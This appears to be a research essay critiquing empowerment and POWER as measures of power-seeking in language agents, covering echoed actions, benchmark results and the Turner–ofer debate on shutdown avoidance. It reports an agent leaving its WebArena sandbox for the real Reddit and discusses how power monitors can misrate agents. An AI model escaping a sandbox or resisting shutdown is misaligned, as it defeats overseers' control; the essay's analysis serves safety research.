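A history also preserves an echo for the rest of the run, whereas a previous-action field holds it for one step. The difference matters for EELMA, which compares an action with an observation some random number of steps later. In a constructed example, an agent in a locked room chooses uniformly and independently at every step. The evaluator samples the very next observation one time in ten and a later one otherwise. This corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9, the value that Song and colleagues use when they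 calculate maximum empowerment for the Tower of Hanoi. The scores, in bits, would be:

| What the sampled observation repeats | Four possible commands | 1,024 possible commands |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most recent command | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Every command so far | 2 | 10 |

A previous-action field usually shows a later command by the time the evaluator looks. A match is often a coincidence when there are only four commands, but it is strong evidence when there are 1,024. The full history always contains the relevant command, and a reader who knows how long the history was before the action can find it.

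### Why contrastive training tends to keep echoes

EELMA trains a network to score the true later observation above the others in its batch. The argument below is our inference from that objective, and Song and colleagues do not test it.

Wording that the environment picks at random does not help the network, and encoding it leaves less room for useful information in the 32 numbers that represent each text. Training should therefore tend to discard it.

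An echo helps identify the true observation. If the agent searches for "blue ceramic kettle", the later observation that contains those words is probably the true one, since few of the other 255 will contain them. The match is also easy for EELMA to learn, because it uses the same text encoder for actions and observations, and texts that share words often have similar embeddings even before training.

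Only the score that uses the action can benefit from the echo. EELMA's estimate is the average difference between that score and the one without the action, so the echo raises the estimate. A real effect, such as a deleted file missing from a later listing, raises it in the same way, and the objective does not distinguish between the two.

Training favours echoes less strongly when the current observation already identifies the run, because the network can then eliminate most of the batch without looking at the action. If a batch of 256 draws evenly on 200 runs, it will contain on average about 1.3 other observations from the same run, so using the action can improve the objective by at most about 1.2 bits. The same limit applies to real control, so it makes the whole action less important without favouring either the echoed part or the part that exerts control.

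The effect of an echo also depends on the length of the observation. In the web experiments below, an observation can be up to 4,096 tokens long, and compressing it into 32 numbers may lose a quoted command of a few words. A short error message may contain little besides the echo, so echoes probably affect EELMA more in tool replies than on full web pages.

The comparisons with known answers do not show how large the effect is, because neither the original nor the reworded observations in the two games quote the agent's moves. EELMA takes its contrastive approach from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which tested it on synthetic benchmarks and the cooperative game Overcooked, so those tests do not cover written replies either. Adding "You typed ..." to every observation in the grid game would be a simple way to measure the effect. Control, calculated from the positions,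 would stay the same, so any increase in EELMA's estimate would come from the echo.

### The previous-action field in WebArena

Song and colleagues also apply EELMA to WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on sandboxed copies of websites. At each step, the prompt gives the agent a text version of the page, the page's address, the objective and a field headed "PREVIOUS ACTION". If that field also entered EELMA's text encoder, the scores partly reflect the agent's own action repeated in the observation.

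The paper does not make clear whether EELMA's input included the agent's previous action, though two details suggest that it did. It lists the previous action and the agent's reasoning among the contents of the trajectories EELMA used. It also puts the previous action in a template for the "observation", which is its word for EELMA's input.

Other details suggest that the encoder did not receive the whole template. Song and colleagues write that the web experiments needed an encoder with a longer context for "full-page observations", which may mean the page alone. They also present their method as one that needs no goals, but the template contains the objective, so passing all of it to the encoder would have included the goals. Settling the question would require the exact strings that their code passed to the encoder in these runs.

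Echoed output could contribute enough to matter. Average scores for the three OpenAI models in this test, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, range from 0.36 to 0.71 bits across the four websites, and the one-step echo of 1,024 equally likely commands in the table above gives 0.54 bits. But a real agent's choices are much less varied than that once the page is known, and many of its actions are clicks on numbered elements, so the true contribution may be close to zero.

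In the two games, Song and colleagues gave agents a memory of their own responses from up to three earlier steps, and the score in the Tower of Hanoi rose from about 0.3 to about 0.4 bits. If the encoder received those responses too, an echo could have caused some of the rise. But the agents also earned more reward with more memory, which an echo in the measurement cannot explain, so better play is the more likely cause.

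### Invalid calls in customer service

The clearest sign of echoes in published results comes from τ-bench. In this benchmark, an agent follows written policies as it talks to a simulated customer and calls functions that read or change a company's records. Song and colleagues tested three of Alibaba's 2024 Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

In the airline domain, empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and ranked the models in the same order as their rewards. The models passed between 28% and 34% of 50 tasks, or 14 to 17 tasks if each model attempted each task once. Three models ranked at random would also match the reward order one time in six, so the agreement is encouraging but weak evidence.

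In the retail domain, where the models passed only 3 to 7% of 115 tasks, the order reversed and smaller models scored higher. Song and colleagues attribute this to the smaller models inventing many different invalid function calls. These calls produced many different error messages, and EELMA measured the relationship between the calls and the messages as influence.

A constructed example shows how this can rank a weak agent above a better one. Suppose the weak agent chooses with equal probability among 16 invalid calls, each of which returns a different error. Its raw-text score is 4 bits, but its control of the records is 0. The better agent chooses with equal probability among four valid changes, each of which leaves the records in a different state. Its raw-text score and its control of the records are both 2 bits.

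Song and colleagues plot the retail empowerment scores but give no numbers for them in their discussion. They do report a rank correlation of 0.71 between empowerment and reward across all six combinations of model and domain. Suppose all three airline rewards were higher than all three retail rewards, as the pass rates suggest. If every retail empowerment score had also been below the lowest airline score, 0.59, the correlation would have been at least 0.77, whatever the order within retail. At least one retail score must therefore have been above 0.59, which means that a model that failed at least 93% of its tasks had a higher empowerment score than one that passed at least 28%.

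Under the same assumption, the retail scores were not in exactly the reverse order of the rewards, since no such ordering gives 0.71. Song and colleagues probably mean that the scores were in reverse order of model size, and that the rewards did not rise steadily from the smallest model to the largest.

Their explanation is consistent with an echo, and they report that more capable models made fewer distinct calls. But they do not report scores with the error messages removed, so the size of the effect is unknown. Some of the retail score may come from valid calls that returned or changed real records.

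Song and colleagues treat the retail result as a boundary condition, arguing that empowerment becomes less informative when all the models perform near the floor. This is reasonable advice for someone using empowerment to predict benchmark success, but it is a problem for a measure that is supposed to work without goals, because an evaluator can only tell that agents are near the floor by scoring them on tasks. The plain-language summary accompanying the paper omits this exception and includes the claim that empowerment "reliably predicts" performance in customer service.

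Low pass rates are also a poor guide to whether a score comes from echoes. An agent that cancels the wrong order fails its task but still changes the company's records. An agent that passes a third of its tasks may make many invalid calls in the rest. The airline scores could also include echoes, even though they fall in the expected order. The smallest model's airline score was 80% of the largest model's, and the published results don't show how much of either score came from errors.

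The distinction matters more for safety than for predicting success. The project page *EELMA* (2025) presents the method as a response to concern about power-seeking and the lack of empirical ways to measure power in language agents. A monitor built to measure power could rate an agent that keeps failing to call a function as more powerful than one that quietly changes records.

### Comparison with measures of diversity

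Song and colleagues argue that empowerment improves on simpler measures of varied behaviour because it captures whether different actions reliably lead to different outcomes, not just whether different outcomes occur. For example, mutual information, unlike a measure of diversity, distinguishes the room with chutes from the open room.

An echo undermines this advantage because it varies and depends reliably on the action. When the observation repeats the whole action, the empowerment score is the entropy of the actions, which is one of the diversity measures being compared. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with reward.

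| Measure | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, from EELMA | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Ratio of unique states | −0.38 | 0.60 |

These results are evidence against the most extreme version of the worry about echoes, that EELMA's scores in τ-bench are little more than action entropy. If that were true, the two rows should look alike, but they have opposite signs. The scores therefore also reflect something else, at least in the comparison between the two domains.

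The evidence that empowerment is the best predictor is much weaker. If empowerment and reward were unrelated, six points would produce a correlation of at least 0.71, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. A correlation of at least 0.39 with 16 points would be about as likely. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because they treat the points as independent when they come from the same few models. In τ-bench, the ratio of unique states predicted reward nearly as well as empowerment did, with a correlation of 0.60, although it did badly in WebArena.

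Pooling the domains also hides the retail reversal. Six points make 15 pairs, nine of which compare an airline result with a retail one. The correlation of 0.71 therefore depends more on the difference between the two domains than on differences between models within the same domain. Song and colleagues call the τ-bench values descriptive for a similar reason, since the analysis combines a case where the measure worked with one where it failed.

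Song and colleagues report much higher correlations, from 0.83 to 0.94, on three of the four individual WebArena sites. Each site has only four models, and without ties, a rank correlation over four points can only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on down. These values must therefore come from a different statistic or from more points than the four averages. The fourth site, a shop, showed no clear relationship. They suggest that the models could navigate the shop but struggled to reason about prices, in which case a high score would be accurate but would not predict success.

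### Asking a language model for the score

Song and colleagues also attribute the failure of their prompted estimator to confusing diversity with control. Gemini's estimates were 10 to 25 times too high, partly because their scale and definition differed from those of the reference.

The prompt may have produced much of this excess. It listed 3.25, 4.80 and 6.15 as examples of good scores, to encourage the model to use decimals. A model that ignored the data and always answered 3.25, the lowest example, would be about 24 times too high in Gridworld and 11 times too high in the Tower of Hanoi compared with the directly calculated averages, which is almost exactly the reported range. The size of the error is therefore weak evidence of how well Gemini understood the task, though the match doesn't prove that it copied the examples.

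The data in the prompt were also inadequate. In the published example, the prompt gave the number of visits to a state, the number of different actions and next states, a few samples of each, and the average reward. It did not show which action led to which state. The open room and the room with chutes would both appear as four actions and four next states, so a reader could not use those counts to distinguish them. A fair test would supply the count for each pair of action and next state and ask for effective empowerment in bits.

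### Qwen's visits to the real Reddit

Another surprising score in WebArena has a different cause. Qwen2.5-32B did poorly on tasks in a sandboxed copy of Reddit, but its empowerment was around 0.4 bits, similar to that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. Song and colleagues found that Qwen had left the sandbox in 43 of 106 runs (40.6%), more than twice the rate of any other model.

They call this "jailbreaking", a word that more often means tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. Here the model seems to have confused the copy of Reddit with the real site. Of its visits outside the sandbox, 57% were to the real Reddit, 18% to Reddit's help site, and 21% to a blank page.

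The paper says in its results that the visits "artificially" inflate the estimate, but in its limitations it describes them as "genuine but task-irrelevant control". The second description is more accurate, because the agent changes the browser's state when it enters a different address and a different page loads. The page's address may repeat what the agent typed, but it also shows where the browser now is. In the retail case, by contrast, an invalid call could produce a new message without changing the company's records.

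Song and colleagues do not report a score without these runs, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's result the runs explain. They are a nuisance for predicting success on the Reddit tasks, but they may be the most important runs in the data for checking whether the sandbox confines the agent. A correction that removed them along with the echoes would hide the agent's access to the open internet.

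## Why recording every action makes all states look equally powerful

An echo can inflate a score and also erase the difference between two scores. A log of the agent's commands grows at the same rate whether or not the commands do anything, so an agent at a dead machine can produce as many different logs as an agent at a working one. This problem led to a long online argument about POWER, which measures power by rewards instead of bits.

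### The definition of POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *reward function* R represents a goal by giving every state a number. The agent adds up the rewards of the states it passes through, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. Here γ is between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

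Write V*(s, γ) for the best total the agent can achieve from state s under R. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1, even though the totals grow without limit.

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions used for the average. If the only possible goal is to be switched off, the off state has the highest POWER. A common neutral choice is to draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. The values below assume uniform draws between 0 and 1 and a very patient agent, for whom only the final state matters. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in any of n final states has a POWER of n/(n + 1), because the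 agent picks the best of n draws.

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. The action that seeks more POWER is not always the best one for most goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two thirds of the reward draws. This can happen because POWER averages how good the best outcome is rather than counting how often an action leads to it.

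### One ending or a million

Alexander Turner, the paper's first author, illustrated the theory with a small diagram. From the starting state, going down leads to one final state. Going right leads to a state from which the agent can reach three others. Each of the four final states is best for a quarter of the reward draws, so going right is optimal for three quarters of them.

The commenter ofer objected that one could imagine the single final state as a million different states that look alike. If there are k copies and the agent can choose among them, going down is optimal with probability k/(k + 3). This probability is 1/4 for one copy, 1/2 for three and more than 99.999% for a million.

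The agent has to be able to choose between the copies. If the environment instead picks one at random, as it picks the wording in independent paraphrase, going down yields the average of k rewards, which approaches 1/2 as k grows. For large k, going down is therefore the best option only if all three alternatives are below about 1/2, which has a probability of about 1/8. Copies that the agent can't choose between make going down less likely to be the best option, even though the ending is unchanged.

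The theorems in the paper start from any reward function, whether or not its rewards are independent, and cover all the ways of reassigning those rewards among the states. Roughly, if the futures that follow one action include a relabelled copy of those that follow another, at least as many reassignments favour the first action as the second. But this method also treats look-alike states as separate, so most reassignments turn a goal that values all the look-alikes equally into one that prefers some of them to others.

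In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses such copies in an engineering proposal. Suppose designers replace an agent's off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reassignments favour entering it. Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues then face a dilemma. If they accept the result, designers can remove the threat by teaching agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value all these similar states about equally, counting states no longer shows that it would avoid an ordinary shutdown.

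The dilemma is a good argument against simply counting states, but it doesn't rule out counting the differences that matter to the agent's goals. If all the Dreamland states have the same reward, they count as one final state, and going right in Turner's diagram is again optimal for 3/4 of the draws. But this also assumes that the three endings on the right differ in ways that matter to the agent. A diagram of states can't establish that, because it is a claim about the agent's goals.

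### Three records of every action

Some of ofer's other examples involve copies that really exist. In one, a student writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. In another, the state is the whole transcript of a sales chatbot's conversation with a customer, including any messages the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window. A third adds an action logger to an existing environment. The logger influences nothing, but its contents become part of the state.

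Without a record of every action, different sequences of actions often lead to the same state, and a dead agent has fewer states ahead of it than a living one. The record gives each sequence its own state, so the state graph becomes a regular tree, in which every state has the same number of branches. If rewards are independent, a state's POWER depends only on the shape of the graph ahead of it, so ofer concluded that every state has the same POWER.

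All states have equal POWER only if the tree never ends. Turner pointed out that the theorems don't cover an infinite number of states, and ofer replied that a finite tree would do. In a finite tree, a state near the end has fewer endings ahead of it than a state near the start, so it has less POWER. States at the same step still have equal POWER, which is enough for ofer's purpose because an agent choosing between two actions compares states at the same step.

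For the chatbot's transcript to form a regular tree, the customer's replies must also be predictable. Suppose the chatbot has one message left and can send either of two. If the customer has gone, the chatbot chooses the better of two final transcripts, and its POWER is 2/3, or about 0.67. If the customer is still there and gives one of two replies at random, the expected reward for each message is the average of two transcripts' rewards, and POWER falls to 37/60, or about 0.62.

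A constructed example shows how a log affects both measures. A machine has an arm that starts at the bottom. For ten steps, an agent types either "raise", which lifts the arm one notch, or "hold", which leaves it in place. Nothing changes after the tenth step. If the machine is on, the arm can finish at any of 11 heights, and if it is off, the arm never moves. In both cases, the agent can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different logs of its commands.

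| State includes | Machine | Possible final states | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm only | On | 11 | 3.46 | 0.917 |
| Arm only | Off | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Arm and log | On | 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |
| Arm and log | Off | 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |

An evaluator who compared only the scores with the log would conclude that the agent loses nothing when the machine is switched off. The identity that separates control from the surface term shows the difference. Suppose the agent types each command half the time, the reply shows both the log and the arm, and only the arm counts as the environment state. With the machine on, the raw-text score of 10 bits consists of 2.71 bits of control and 7.29 bits of surface term. With the machine off, all 10 bits are surface term.

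Turner and colleagues offer POWER partly as an improvement on empowerment, which depends on an arbitrary number of steps and can miss control over what happens along the way. But POWER has no advantage here, because recording every action multiplies the reachable states that both measures depend on.

Including the log in the state also changes predictions about the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent first decides whether to leave the machine on. If the state includes only the machine and its arm, leaving it on can lead to 11 of the 12 possible endings and is optimal for 11/12 of the reward draws. If the state also includes the log, each choice can lead to 1,024 endings, and leaving the machine on is optimal for only half of the reward draws.

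### Turner's reply

Turner once thought that the theorems depended on subjective modelling choices, but he changed his mind. His argument has four steps:

1. The model consists of states, actions and a rule for what follows each action.

2. A trained agent is a function from an encoded state, such as a game screen, to an encoded action, such as a number that a computer passes to the game. These encodings are a fact about how somebody built the agent.

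3. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees now and on its latest action, the encodings and the workings of the environment together determine the model.

4. A claim that one state is really many is therefore a claim about the encoding, and people can check it.

Turner applies this to Pac-Man, in a position where a ghost is about to kill the player on the left and the rest of the maze is open on the right. He says the claim that being killed by the ghost is really "5 googolplex" different states is testable and false. For it to be true, the agent's input would have to distinguish that many game-over screens, and it would have to be possible to write reward functions that distinguish them too. If both conditions held, he says, optimal agents really would tend to die immediately. One can check the claim from the encodings and the rules of the game, without running a dangerous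 agent.

This is a convincing answer when a critic has only imagined the copies. It is less helpful for language agents whose input includes the whole conversation, because the copies would often count as real under Turner's test.

Turner agrees that POWER is constant if the state is just the text so far and the conversation continues whatever happens. He also says there is then no *instrumental convergence*, the tendency for most goals to favour the same means, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. His reason is that nothing in the world can expand or restrict the agent's ability to write its next string. The model has the same structure as a task of filling numbered slots with strings. Most goals give an agent no reason to prefer particular strings in that task, so they give it none in the chatbot's world either, however complicated that world is.

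In reply, ofer imagined a message that "hacks" the customer, who then starts a process that takes over most internet-connected computers to maximise the customer's recorded payments. Turner answered that this example shows only that one goal can reward such a message, whereas instrumental convergence requires that most goals reward it.

Both points can be right. A flat POWER score doesn't make a chatbot safe if its actual goal is to maximise payments. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) supports a similarly limited reading, although it uses finite decision trees with goals defined over final outcomes. It argues that in many situations the agent's options can't be ranked by any notion of power that could be a convergent goal, so convergence doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

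Turner's conclusion also requires that the agent can always keep writing. If the agent has to stop because the customer leaves or it is shut down, the tree is no longer regular and some states have more POWER than others. ofer agreed that his argument doesn't apply where an agent can lose its ability to influence the environment.

### A logger that changes nothing

The action logger makes Turner's position harder to accept. Suppose most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown in some environment. Adding a logger that affects nothing makes the state graph a regular tree, and by Turner's account the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. This made no sense to ofer, because a log that is a tiny part of the environment shouldn't change which actions are best for most goals.

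Turner replied that the logger changes what "most goals" means. The original goals depend on the rest of the world and ignore the log. Carrying them over to the new model unchanged leaves the same actions optimal, including avoiding shutdown. But these goals are now a small and unusually structured group. Most reward functions over the new states assign unrelated values to situations that differ only in the log, and overall these functions don't favor staying on.

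Rewards that depend on a log can also make any behaviour optimal. A reward of 1 if the log begins with a chosen list of actions, and 0 otherwise, makes those actions optimal even if they are pointless twitching. Turner thinks this is much harder to do with rewards that depend on ordinary states. He challenged ofer to write a reward based on Pac-Man's game states that makes an optimal player begin by circling the level counterclockwise.

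Turner also objected that the logger is supernatural, because it records the agent's choices even after something has blown the agent up. A security camera would also record what a robot does, but a destroyed robot could no longer affect the recording, so the usual reasons for avoiding death would apply. In reply, ofer suggested imagining the robot shut in a box, unable to affect anything outside it. Its choices could still leave traces even though it had lost nearly all its influence.

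He also argued that this happens even without an explicit log if one can work out the agent's past actions from every state it can reach. One can normally do so when the state gives the location of every atom and the physics is deterministic and reversible, except where two actions have identical effects. A sufficiently detailed model of the world may therefore record the agent's actions even if nobody added a log.

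By this stage, ofer and Turner agreed that POWER is flat when rewards are independent across such detailed states. The remaining question was how to weight the goals. In ofer's view, the weights should reflect how likely we are to encounter an AI with each goal, and so favour goals with short descriptions. Few goals that depend on a long log are simple. Turner agreed that POWER could use such a distribution, but doubted that simplicity alone would bring the tendency back, because there are many simple ways to reward particular histories. He did expect it to return for the goals people give to agents, which are much more structured than random ones.

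The tendency doesn't need every goal to ignore the log. In the machine example, suppose a share w of the weight is on goals that look only at the machine and its arm, with the rest on goals that give every detailed state its own independent reward. Leaving the machine on is then optimal with probability

w × 11/12 + (1 − w) × 1/2.

If w is 1/2, this is about 0.71. The log weakens the tendency in proportion to how much the agent's possible goals depend on the log. A modeller who uses independent rewards sets w to 0, perhaps without noticing.

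Turner's answer is therefore right about the mathematics, but it leaves open some of what the encoding was supposed to settle. The encoding determines which goals one can write down, but not which of them an agent is likely to have. Thorstad makes a related criticism of counting reassigned rewards. He argues that the number of ways to harm an old woman crossing the street does little to raise the chance that a person will value one of them. Similarly, a large number of possible logs doesn't make an agent likely to care about logs.

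### Who chooses the interface

Another commenter, Adam, accepted that an interface and an environment determine the model, but said the choice of interface is subjective. He proposed a version of Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. In this version, left and right each lead to only one final state, so avoiding the ghost no longer counts as seeking power.

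Adam still thought some encodings were better than others. One with too few states would produce a poor player, which counts against his own version, and one with too many would be unwieldy, which counts against ofer's. He thought the models between these extremes would mostly be similar and would probably lead to similar conclusions about power-seeking.

Turner answered that the interface is an empirical matter, since it depends on which agent people build, and that it doesn't have to be unique. To make a prediction, one lists the encodings designers might use, chooses a distribution of goals for each, and works out what the theory implies. Turner thought it plausible, but didn't claim, that the choice of encoding would make little difference in practice.

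Language agents give us reason to think the choice of state encoding matters. A designer might give an agent only the current page or the whole conversation so far, and both choices are ordinary. With independent rewards, the results can differ as much as they do in the machine table, where leaving the machine on is optimal for 11/12 of goals under one encoding and half under the other. The results may agree if the agent's goals ignore the transcript, but that agreement comes from the assumption about goals.

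### Different states for prediction and measurement

One way to reconcile the two sides, which neither Turner nor ofer proposes, is to define states differently for different purposes. Predictions of what an optimal agent will choose would use the agent's own encoding, as Turner recommends. The evaluator would select variables, such as the height of the arm, to measure how much control an agent has over the world.

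The apparent contradiction in the machine example disappears once we separate what the agent is likely to do from what it could do to the arm. An agent that sees and cares about its log may have no reason to keep the machine on, because it can write any log it likes either way. It still has up to 3.46 bits of control over the arm with the machine on and none with it off. A flat POWER score computed from transcripts could therefore be correct for most arbitrary goals over transcripts without measuring how much a shutdown limits the agent.

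The proposal also needs to require each prediction to specify which differences matter to the agent's goals, because the same encoding gives 11/12, 1/2 or anything in between, depending on w. If developers train an agent on people's ratings of its transcripts, it may come to care about wording for its own sake. An agent whose reward depends only on whether a booking appears in a database may not.

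Even with that amendment, the theory is of limited use for understanding actual language agents. Turner and colleagues caution that trained agents are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partly observable. A web page, for instance, may show little of the records behind it. Turner expected his argument about encodings to hold in such cases, but Adam thought his own objection became stronger, because designers have more freedom to decide what the agent sees.

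Choosing too few variables to measure can hide control as effectively as a log can. This happens in Adam's three-state Pac-Man. Leaving out the machine's log is safe because nothing else in the example depends on its contents. But if an engineer read the log and acted on it, different entries could lead to different events in the world, and an evaluator who left it out would miss some of the agent's influence.

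## Ways to decide which texts describe the same state

An evaluator who has chosen which variables count, such as the height of an arm or the files on a disk, still needs a rule for deciding which texts in the transcripts report the same values. A *state abstraction* is a function f that provides this rule by giving each observation O' a label f(O'). Observations with the same label count as one outcome, so the score becomes I(A;f(O')) instead of I(A;O').

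Researchers have built several kinds of f, mostly for purposes other than measuring empowerment. Nearly all of them remove some of the variation caused by paraphrase. Echoes are harder to remove, because a word that repeats the agent's command may also be the only sign of what the command did.

### What grouping does to the score

The label depends on nothing but the text, so action, text and label form a chain, A → O' → f(O'). The data-processing inequality then gives

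**I(A;f(O')) ≤ I(A;O').**

The chain rule gives the exact loss:

I(A;O') − I(A;f(O')) = I(A;O'|f(O')).

The right-hand side is the information about the action contained in differences between texts in the same group. Grouping removes this information whether it came from an echo or from a real effect. If f puts every text into one group, the score is 0 bits whether the agent is in the locked room or can delete any file on the disk. A low score therefore doesn't show that an abstraction is right.

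Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability among four commands. Two of them delete a file and return "Deleted budget.txt" and "Deleted payroll.txt". The other two are nonsense and return "Unknown command: frobnicate" and "Unknown command: reticulate". If the environment state is the set of files, the two nonsense commands have the same outcome because they leave the files unchanged. The three possible outcomes then have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and control is 1.5 bits.

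| Deletion messages | Error messages | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Separate | 2 |
| Separate | Together | 1.5 |
| Together | Separate | 1.5 |
| Together | Together, apart from the deletions | 1 |
| All four messages in one group | | 0 |

A rule that merges the two deletion messages and separates the two error messages is wrong about both pairs but still gives 1.5 bits. The evaluator therefore has to check the rule on pairs of texts whose states are already known. These two pairs make a good test because the messages in each pair differ only in a word that the agent typed. In the deletion messages that word identifies the missing file, but in the error messages it gives no information about the files.

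The inequality holds for every policy, so it also holds for the maximum over policies. It also holds for counting estimates, because a counting estimate is the exact mutual information of the observed frequencies. It may not hold for a trained estimator such as EELMA, because the estimator's error can change with its input.

It also covers only the outcome. Effective empowerment conditions on the starting observation, and grouping starting observations can raise or lower the score. Suppose an agent presses a button half the time, and each press switches a lamp from on to off or from off to on. An evaluator who knows whether the lamp was on at the start finds 1 bit of control. If the lamp starts on half the time and the evaluator merges the two starts, the evaluator can no longer tell from the lamp's final state whether the agent pressed the button, and the score falls to 0. Suppose instead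 that an agent always goes north from the hall and always south from the cellar, reaching different rooms. Its effective empowerment is 0 in both places, but merging the hall and the cellar gives 1 bit.

### Comparing the program's own records

If a program produced the text, the evaluator may be able to read the program's memory instead. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) introduces a tool for this called Jericho. It connects software agents to text adventures, in which the player types commands and reads prose in reply.

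Many of these games store their world as an *object tree*. A room is the parent of the things in it, including the player, and the player is the parent of the things he or she carries. Picking up a lamp moves it from the room's branch to the player's. Jericho uses the tree to find *valid actions*, meaning commands that the game recognises and that change its state:

1. It saves the game.

2. It lists the objects the player can interact with, using either the nouns in the text or the tree itself.

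3. It fills the blanks in each command template, such as "put ___ in ___", with those objects and runs the resulting command.

4. It records the command as valid if the tree has changed, then restores the saved game before trying the next one.

Valid actions are a tiny part of what an agent can type. Hausknecht and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows about 240 billion four-word commands. They suggest that a game might parse 100 million of these, and that perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment.

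To measure empowerment, an evaluator would compare the resulting trees. Suppose ten valid commands lead to six new trees, and every other command leaves the tree unchanged. A deterministic game then has seven possible outcomes, so one-step empowerment is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. Adding nonsense commands doesn't raise this figure, even if each produces a different error message. The method removes the effects of both paraphrase and echoes. It also handles both test pairs correctly, since deleting an object would remove it from the tree and an unknown command would change nothing.

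Comparing the trees with one another also avoids a weakness in the before-and-after check. The tree can change even when the player's command did nothing, for example because another character moved. Jericho can fix the game's random seed, so the evaluator can replay the same moment with different commands and see which differences depend on the command.

The tree does not hold the whole state. Some changes appear only in a game's global variables, and Hausknecht and colleagues say that in rare cases Jericho misses a valid action for this reason. If a game used such a variable to record that an alarm is armed, arming the alarm would count as doing nothing. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, call Jericho's tree "incomplete and sometimes incorrect", because Jericho reconstructs it from the memory of the emulator running the game. For their own set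 of 25 games, they modified the source code to obtain a complete tree with readable names for objects and properties.

Few evaluators of language agents can edit the source code of everything the agent touches, but many can compare copies of a database before and after a run. This comparison doesn't automatically exclude echoes of the agent's own text. A text adventure is unlikely to store the player's commands as objects, but a web shop may well store every search query and failed request. Comparing whole databases would therefore reintroduce the problem of the action logger from the previous section, so someone still has to decide which tables to compare.

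### Grouping replies that imply each other

An evaluator who has only transcripts must group texts by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) does this for a different purpose, to measure the uncertainty in a language model's answer to a question. If a model sometimes answers "Paris" and sometimes "It's Paris", only the wording is uncertain, because both answers mean the same thing.

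The *semantic entropy* method samples several answers to a question and groups two together if each *entails* the other, meaning that a reader could infer either one from the other. A smaller language model, trained to recognise entailment, judges both directions with the question attached to each answer. The method then adds up the probabilities in each group and calculates the entropy over groups. In one published example, the answers are "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Ordinary entropy is 0.94 in natural units (1.36 bits), and semantic entropy is 0.33 (0.47 bits).

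An evaluator could apply the same grouping to an environment's replies and use the groups as labels. "The door does not open" and "The door stays shut" would probably share a label, so many paraphrases would no longer be counted as different states.

The entailment rule correctly keeps the deletion messages apart, because the deletion of budget.txt doesn't imply that payroll.txt is gone. It also separates the error messages, since the fact that "frobnicate" is an unknown command doesn't imply that "reticulate" is one. The four commands therefore score 2 bits, the same as for raw text. The quoted command still counts as a difference because it is part of what the message means. A more accurate entailment model would not help, since these judgments are already correct.

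Kuhn and colleagues require two answers to mean the same thing in the context of a question, and an evaluator can choose that question. If it is "What happened?", the error messages count as different answers. If it is "Which files are missing now that weren't missing before?", both error messages amount to "none", while the deletion messages still differ. The evaluator therefore chooses the state variables by choosing the question.

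Existing tools may not follow the question closely enough for this. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that their entailment judgements were right for 92.7% of them on one question-answering dataset and 95.5% on another. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, designed harder tests, each with 1,000 pairs of answers:

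| Comparison method | Pairs of answers | Should count as | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sentence encoder | A correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed | Different | 0.91 |
| Language model's internal representations | Contradictory answers with the same ending | Different | 0.87 |
| Entailment model | Correct answers of very different lengths | The same | 0.29 |
| Entailment model | A full sentence and the bare name it contains | The same | 0.27 |

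The two studies are compatible, because Hoche and colleagues chose pairs that would expose particular weaknesses. But tool replies closely resemble those pairs. Two replies often share a template and differ only in one name, or report the same fact at very different lengths, one in a word and the other in a paragraph. An encoder that responds mostly to the shared template would group together replies about two different deletions. An entailment model that is sensitive to length would separate a short confirmation from a long one that means the same thing.

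Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads the question and the answer together. They sampled answers from a language model and had another model mark each one right or wrong. They then trained the encoder to place two right answers to a question closer together than a right answer and a wrong one. Using the encoder in place of the usual comparison improved existing uncertainty methods in 120 of 126 settings. The best variant scored 0.76 on average at telling reliable answers from unreliable ones, compared with 0.68 for the strongest alternative and 0.5 for guessing.

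These results concern trivia-style answers and images, and may not carry over to a file system. The message "Unknown command: frobnicate" doesn't mention files. To group it with the other error, the encoder would have to infer that an unrecognised command leaves every file unchanged, a fact about the tool that it didn't learn in training.

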